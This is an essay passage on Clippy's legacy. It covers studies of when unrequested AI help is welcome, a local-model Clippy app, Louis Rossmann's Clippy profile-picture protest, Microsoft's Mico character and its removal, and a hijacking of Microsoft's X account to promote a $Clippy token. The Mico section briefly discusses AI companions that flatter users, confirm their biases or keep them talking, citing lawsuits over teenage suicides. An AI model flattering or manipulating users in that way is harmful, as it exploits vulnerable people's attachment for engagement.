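A field study suggests that the timing of unrequested help makes a large difference to how programmers respond. For *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added an assistant to a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of the researchers worked. Fifteen professional programmers used it for five days on their own projects, and it made 229 unrequested offers to improve their code. When an offer came just after a commit, which records a finished piece of work, they took it up 52% of the time. When it came in the middle of a task, for example after they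 had rejected an edit by the AI, they dismissed it 62% of the time. They needed about 45 seconds to make sense of a well-timed suggestion, compared with about 101 seconds for help they had requested.

Kuo and colleagues did not assign the moments at random, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Someone who has just rejected the AI's work has a separate reason to refuse more of it. Offering help at that point resembles the way Clippy repeated offers after a refusal, and it was about as unpopular.

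In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), Li, Maram and colleagues built and tested PEARL, an AI helper for a puzzle game that teaches programming. By default, PEARL commented every time a player connected two parts of the puzzle, though players could turn the comments off. Ten people with computer science degrees played one level with PEARL and another with a display of how other players had solved it. At least five minimized or abandoned PEARL. Four complained specifically about its interruptions, and one said it gave the answer before being asked. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several valued it when they had gone looking for it. Li and colleagues call this pattern the "Clippy failure mode". The study was very small, and the two tools differed in more than how they offered help, but the complaints are direct evidence that the interruptions bothered some players.

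What an assistant offers also matters. *ProAgent* (2025) tested a system that watches for moments to help in daily life. The 20 participants liked concrete information, such as arrival times and price comparisons, but often saw general questions about whether they needed help as pointless interruptions.

Another approach is to let users decide when and how an assistant offers help. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) had 16 writers spend a week using a text editor that let them create their own AI helpers. A writer could set one to suggest evidence only after a pause and only if a claim lacked support. The second condition is needed because a writer who pauses may be stuck, concentrating or rereading. The design drew on principles that Horvitz published in 1999, after his work on Lumière. The writers often ignored suggestions, even from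 helpers they had designed, to avoid losing their flow. They found suggestions less intrusive when these appeared as small visual cues and didn't tell them what to do.

These results suggest that people respond best to unrequested help when they have just finished something, when the help contains specific information, and when they have chosen the circumstances in which it appears. Clippy's letter prompt appeared as the user began to write, contained a general question, and followed a rule the user had not set.

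### A language model behind Clippy's face

Some programmers have reversed the joke by giving Clippy the abilities it lacked. In May 2025 Felix Rieseberg released *Clippy*, a free desktop program with no connection to Microsoft. It presents a modern language model as the old paperclip, in a window styled after 1990s software.

The program runs the model on the user's own computer, so nothing the user types has to leave it. The user first picks a model to download, such as Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2 or Microsoft's own Phi-4. Each is a large file of numbers that the model learned in training. When the user types a question, a free program called llama.cpp uses those numbers to calculate a reply one fragment at a time, and the text appears in Clippy's chat window. Once the model is installed, the program goes online only to check for updates, and OSTechNix notes that users can turn off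 this check. The replies are worse than Copilot's because a model small enough for a home computer is much weaker than the ones Copilot uses.

Rieseberg made *Clippy* as an example to show other developers how to use local models in programs built with Electron, a tool for making desktop software with web technology. He also calls the app a love letter to the original Clippy and its illustrator, Kevan Atteberry, and suggests that anyone who dislikes the app should consider it satire.

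This Clippy can hold a conversation, and it runs only if someone chooses to install it. Downes (2025) called the program fun in *Clippy*, a short post on an education blog, but admitted to not having tried it: "I don't actually want Clippy on my computer".

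## 2025 and 2026: the protest profile picture, Mico and its removal

Most of Copilot's critics still used Clippy's name as an insult, but Louis Rossmann, a repair technician and YouTuber, used it as a compliment. He campaigns for consumer rights, especially people's right to repair what they own. On 7 August 2025 he posted a video asking viewers to change their profile picture to Clippy. He agreed that Clippy had been one of the worst annoyances of its day, but argued that products have since become so much worse that people would now welcome it back.

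### Rossmann's argument

Rossmann started from testimony that a former Facebook employee had given at a US Senate hearing that spring. The former employee said that Meta, Facebook's owner, tracked when teenage girls deleted selfies and then showed them beauty advertisements, on the theory that a girl who deletes a selfie probably feels bad about herself. Meta has disputed the testimony.

Hamilton (2025), in *Clippy PFP Movement / Change Your Profile Picture to Clippy*, describes the comparison that followed. In the 1990s, Microsoft got into trouble for bundling its web browser with Windows. Someone upgrading an old Dell computer then might get a "free" copy of Office, which included Clippy. What users told Clippy was never sold to anyone else. Rossmann said that if he started up that old computer today, Clippy would still be there, eager to help.

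That last remark is more about ownership than privacy. A program installed from a disc in 1997 keeps working for as long as the computer does, and its maker can't change the terms. Rossmann contrasted this with companies that change the terms after a sale, or disable a product until the owner pays again and then treat it as illegal for anyone else to restore it. He also complained about firms that sell people's data to train AI, and accused YouTube of leaving sexual spam in its comment sections while removing ordinary comments.

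His supporters added their own grievances. The Daily Dot quotes commenters who wrote that Clippy would never put an AI overview on every search result or read someone's period-tracking app to help advertisers. Others objected to AI age checks and to new paywalls on services they had already bought.

The comparison is accurate about data. The Assistant in Office 97 kept no lasting profile of anyone, mainly because Microsoft had neither an easy way to collect what people typed nor much reason to. Many home computers were rarely online in 1997, and the company made its money by selling copies of Office outright.

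At least one company's cartoon assistant was collecting personal data while Clippy was still part of Office. In *Change your profile picture to clippy. I'm serious*, a discussion of the video on a privacy forum, one member was reminded of Clippy's "unholy cousin", BonziBuddy. This talking purple gorilla was a desktop helper that people could download from about 1999. It showed advertisements, and its maker later paid a penalty to US regulators for collecting personal information from children.

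Rossmann's supporters also remember Clippy more kindly than its users did. *The Daily Dot* writes that people could easily dismiss it or turn it off for good, though many users denied this at the time. The supporters also praise Clippy for learning nothing about its users, which Nass had counted as a fault. By 2025 this had become attractive, because people had seen what companies did with information about their users.

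### How far it spread, and whether it could work

The video had 2.3 million views and more than 39,000 comments after five days, according to *The Daily Dot*. Hamilton counted 830,000 views in four days for a video of the streamer Asmongold talking about the campaign, and 6,900 upvotes in two days for a Reddit meme about it. Artists also joined in. A drawing of Clippy in a paper pirate hat got 2,400 upvotes on a forum for users of a free painting program.

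These figures measure attention, and there is no reliable count of how many people changed their picture. *The Daily Dot* probably exaggerates when it attributes all 39,000 comments to people who had changed theirs. Still, Clippy was a rare profile picture before August 2025, and within a few days it was common on YouTube and easy to find on X.

Rossmann wanted the pictures to show companies how many people objected. He addressed YouTubers and users of Slack, a workplace chat program, and imagined a chief executive logging in to find 10,000 Clippys and realizing that the company could no longer get away with mistreating its customers. He compared the effect to the Sons of the Harpy, the masked rebels in *Game of Thrones* who fight to restore slavery.

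The Slack part of the plan was much riskier for participants than the YouTube part. An employee who uses a Clippy picture on a work account is criticizing the company under their own name, in front of their boss, while a stranger who uses one on YouTube risks nothing and can be ignored. A company would find it hard to ignore ten thousand employees doing this, but there is no sign that it happened at any large company.

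Members of the privacy forum worried about slacktivism, in which people make a small gesture of support, feel they have done their part and do nothing more. One was reminded of Kony 2012, a viral campaign against a Ugandan warlord that many people joined online and soon forgot. Another preferred to phone and e-mail elected representatives, whose staff record what people contact them about.

A supporter replied with a guess about Rossmann's reasons. Rossmann had recently phoned the payment company Visa during a livestream to complain about the censorship of games on the online store Steam, and had asked his viewers to phone too. Visa answered so quickly that hardly anyone else could have been calling. The supporter argued that if people won't make a phone call, getting them to do something easy and visible is better than nothing. That is a fair defense of the picture as a first step, but it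 doesn't show that people go on to take a second, and the story about Visa suggests that most don't.

The choice of character drew more objections. One forum member had fought with Clippy when it was new and remembered it as a bad design that Microsoft forced on people who had to buy Office anyway. He suggested several other annoying but well-meaning characters, including Dory from *Finding Nemo* and the donkey from *Shrek*. He also doubted that people much younger than him would recognize a paperclip from the 1990s.

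One member replied that companies like Microsoft used to annoy people with experiments they sincerely thought were helpful or cool, whereas products now seem to have an ulterior motive. Another pointed out that Clippy's unpopularity was useful, because hardly anyone had used its picture out of affection, so each new one was probably a protest. If a thousand people switched to a picture of Shrek, some of them would just like Shrek. The same member had never used the Clippy assistant but still knew that it was annoying.

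Neither reply addresses Microsoft's ownership of Clippy. Microsoft sells subscriptions and AI assistants, and is the kind of company Rossmann was criticizing. A protest that makes people fond of a company's old mascot gives that company something to use in its marketing.

This Clippy is also nearly the opposite of the paperclip that some people put beside their names to warn about AI risk, because Clippy stands for a program too simple and isolated to hurt anyone. People worried about a paperclip maximizer think its makers will fail to control it, while Rossmann complains that modern software harms its users by doing exactly what its makers want.

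### Mico, with Clippy underneath

On 23 October 2025, eleven weeks after Rossmann's video, Microsoft introduced Mico, an animated blob that appeared when people talked to the Copilot chatbot aloud. The name comes from "Microsoft Copilot". GeekWire quotes the company's description of Mico as "expressive, customizable, and warm", an optional presence that listened, reacted and changed color with the conversation.

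Tapping Mico repeatedly turned it into Clippy, an Easter egg (an undocumented hidden joke) that *The Verge* (2025) reported on the day of the launch. Jacob Andreou, then a vice president at Microsoft AI, told *The Verge* that in some sense they all lived in Clippy's shadow. There is no evidence that Microsoft was responding to the protest, despite the timing, and the comparison with Clippy was an obvious one to make anyway.

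The joke was a sensible way to handle the comparison. Reporters were certain to mention Clippy, and by mentioning it first Microsoft could present Mico as a successor that avoided Clippy's mistakes. The joke also limited the old character to a form that, like the 2021 emoji, couldn't bother anyone.

Microsoft seems to have designed Mico to avoid some of Clippy's mistakes. Clippy interrupted people while they were writing, whereas Mico appeared only after someone had opened Copilot and started a voice conversation. Mico was on by default, as Clippy had been, but users could turn it off with a setting called "Show Mico". The Associated Press said a big difference from Clippy was that Mico was easy to turn off. Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at MIT, told the agency that Clippy had been poorly matched to users' needs and that people were now much more ready for such a character.

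Andreou told the Associated Press that some companies had avoided giving their AI a body or face, while others were offering AI girlfriends, and that Microsoft wanted to do neither. Mico's face would fall when a user talked about something sad. But the companion was not supposed to tell people what they wanted to hear, confirm their biases or draw them into longer and longer sessions, dangers that Clippy never posed. Flattery might please users in the short term, he said, but it would not bring them closer to their goals.

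Critics of chatbot personalities could point to lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI by the families of teenage boys who had died by suicide after long relationships with chatbots. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into the harm AI companions might do to children, though it did not question Microsoft. Clippy's users were not at risk of growing too attached to it, but a character that remembers people, sounds sympathetic and looks sad when they are sad could keep someone talking to it when they would be better off talking to a friend.

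Suleyman, who was still in charge of Copilot, shared part of this worry. Two months before the launch, he had published an essay arguing that companies should build AI for people, not to be a person, because users would start to believe that a convincing imitation was conscious. Mico fits this advice in one respect, because a blob is much harder to mistake for a person than a realistic human face is. But the essay warned about software that seems to have feelings, and Mico gives that impression when its face reacts to sad news.

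The Associated Press noted that Microsoft depends less on advertising than its main rivals do, and so has less to gain from keeping people talking. But *GeekWire* describes Mico as part of Suleyman's bet that warmth and personality could win users away from ChatGPT, and a company trying to take users from a rival also wants them to come back often. Most of the risk lay in what Copilot said, because a flattering or manipulative answer does harm with or without Mico's animation.

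### Why Mico left voice mode

In August 2026 Microsoft began removing Mico from voice conversations, with the change reaching accounts in waves. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that the character is moving to Learn Live, where it works as a tutor. Copilot's voice mode continues without it. Users' chosen colors and looks for Mico don't carry over, and Microsoft advises anyone who likes theirs to take a screenshot.

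Microsoft says it learned from Mico about warmth, expressiveness and how people want to talk with AI, and that those lessons will shape Copilot from now on. It also says tutoring gives the character more to react to, and so more room to grow. The second reason is plausible, since a tutor responds to right and wrong answers and a face can encourage a struggling student. But it only explains why Microsoft would put Mico in Learn Live, not why it removed Mico from voice mode, since it could have used the character in both.

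*GeekWire* ties the removal to a change of leadership and strategy. In March 2026 Microsoft put Andreou in charge of Copilot and narrowed Suleyman's job to building AI models. In July Andreou told his staff that Copilot should concentrate on "real work" and be "optimized for outcomes". Microsoft removed Mico when it merged the consumer and business versions of Copilot. By then, despite its warm personality, Copilot still had a much smaller audience than ChatGPT.

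Microsoft more likely removed Mico because it had a new plan for Copilot as a whole than because of anything it had learned about animated faces. The same update dropped Group Chat, which let several people talk to Copilot together and had arrived in the same release as Mico. It also closed Copilot Labs, where users could try experimental features. Microsoft was merging its consumer and business versions of Copilot at the time.

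The change of strategy explains Mico's removal more convincingly than the change of leadership does. Andreou had presented Mico to the press himself ten months earlier, so he wasn't an outsider removing a predecessor's project. He had promised then that Copilot would be useful and not merely engaging. He could have believed in the character in October and concluded by the summer that it wasn't helping.

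*GeekWire* places Mico in a long line of Microsoft characters. The line starts with Bob, a 1995 program that replaced the Windows desktop with a cartoon house and a yellow dog as guide, and runs through Clippy to Cortana, a voice assistant whose separate app Microsoft retired in 2023 to make way for Copilot. These characters didn't all fail in the same way. Microsoft removed Clippy after years of complaints from people who couldn't avoid it. It fixed that fault with Mico, which appeared only in a part of the product that people had to open, but it didn't give them a strong reason to want the character. Microsoft seems to have removed Mico because it didn't matter enough to the company's plans.

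The Clippy Easter egg still worked shortly before the change. On 31 July 2026, kurtsh (2026) explained in *HOWTO* that about 12 quick taps on Mico would bring up the paperclip, on the web or in the mobile app. This worked only in the consumer version, with a personal Microsoft account and Mico visible in voice mode. Each account therefore loses that route to Clippy when its update arrives. Microsoft didn't mention the Easter egg when explaining the move, so it is unclear whether tapping the tutor in Learn Live does anything.

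### The hijacked account

Two months later, on Thursday 1 October 2026, someone took over Microsoft's official X account, which had more than 13 million followers, and used it to promote a cryptocurrency called $Clippy. Endicott (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Microsoft's X account to promote a Clippy cryptocurrency*, wrote that he had not predicted Clippy would return this way.

A Chinese news report based on the site Windows Latest, 新浪网's *微软官方X账号被劫持，黑客借Clippy推广加密货币* (2026), describes the posts. An account posing as Clippy posted a picture of the paperclip in front of the green hill from the Windows XP desktop and asked how many likes it would take to bring Clippy back. Microsoft's hijacked account followed that account and reposted the picture, answering that Clippy would return for 500,000 likes. The attackers also replaced Microsoft's profile picture with Clippy, according to Capstone Technologies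 Group's *Crypto Scammers Hijack Microsoft's Official X Account in Infostealer Campaign*.

People who remembered Microsoft's 2021 vote on the Clippy emoji had good reason to believe the offer, which copied that vote with a target 25 times as high. The Clippy profile picture also looked like a joke Microsoft's marketing staff might make.

The post soon disappeared. About half an hour later, an apology appeared on the account, stating that Microsoft did not support or authorize any token connected with Clippy or with its own shares, and that it would take legal action. The apology then disappeared too. Microsoft told the columnist Kurt Knutsson that neither post was its own, according to WFMD's *Why verified social media accounts can still lead you into a scam* (2026). Capstone Technologies Group, which sells IT services, presents a very similar disclaimer as Microsoft's own guidance, so it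 may have taken the fake apology for a real one. It is unclear why the attackers would post a warning against their own token, though doing so put the token's name in front of Microsoft's followers a second time.

X suspended the account that had posed as Clippy, but another account kept promoting the token. It claimed that $Clippy had a liquidity pool paired with $MSFT, Microsoft's stock symbol. A liquidity pool is a shared reserve of two assets that lets traders swap one for the other. Even if the promoters had paired the token with something that carried Microsoft's symbol, this would not give Microsoft any part in the token or any duty to support its price, though a hurried buyer could easily think it did.

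WFMD describes the episode as an apparent pump-and-dump, in which promoters buy a token cheaply, use publicity to raise its price and sell to latecomers. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers hijacked Microsoft's X account for a scam*, calls $Clippy a meme coin, a token whose value depends on a joke and the hope that others will buy it too. Clippy was well suited to this because millions of people recognized it and many had just spent a year seeing it treated as a lovable relic.

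Microsoft confirmed the break-in and said it had secured the account and removed the posts, and was still investigating. It did not say how the attackers got in or how long they controlled the account. Capstone's headline attributes the break-in to an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords and login data from an infected computer, but the article presents this as only one possibility. Nobody has published a figure for what buyers lost.
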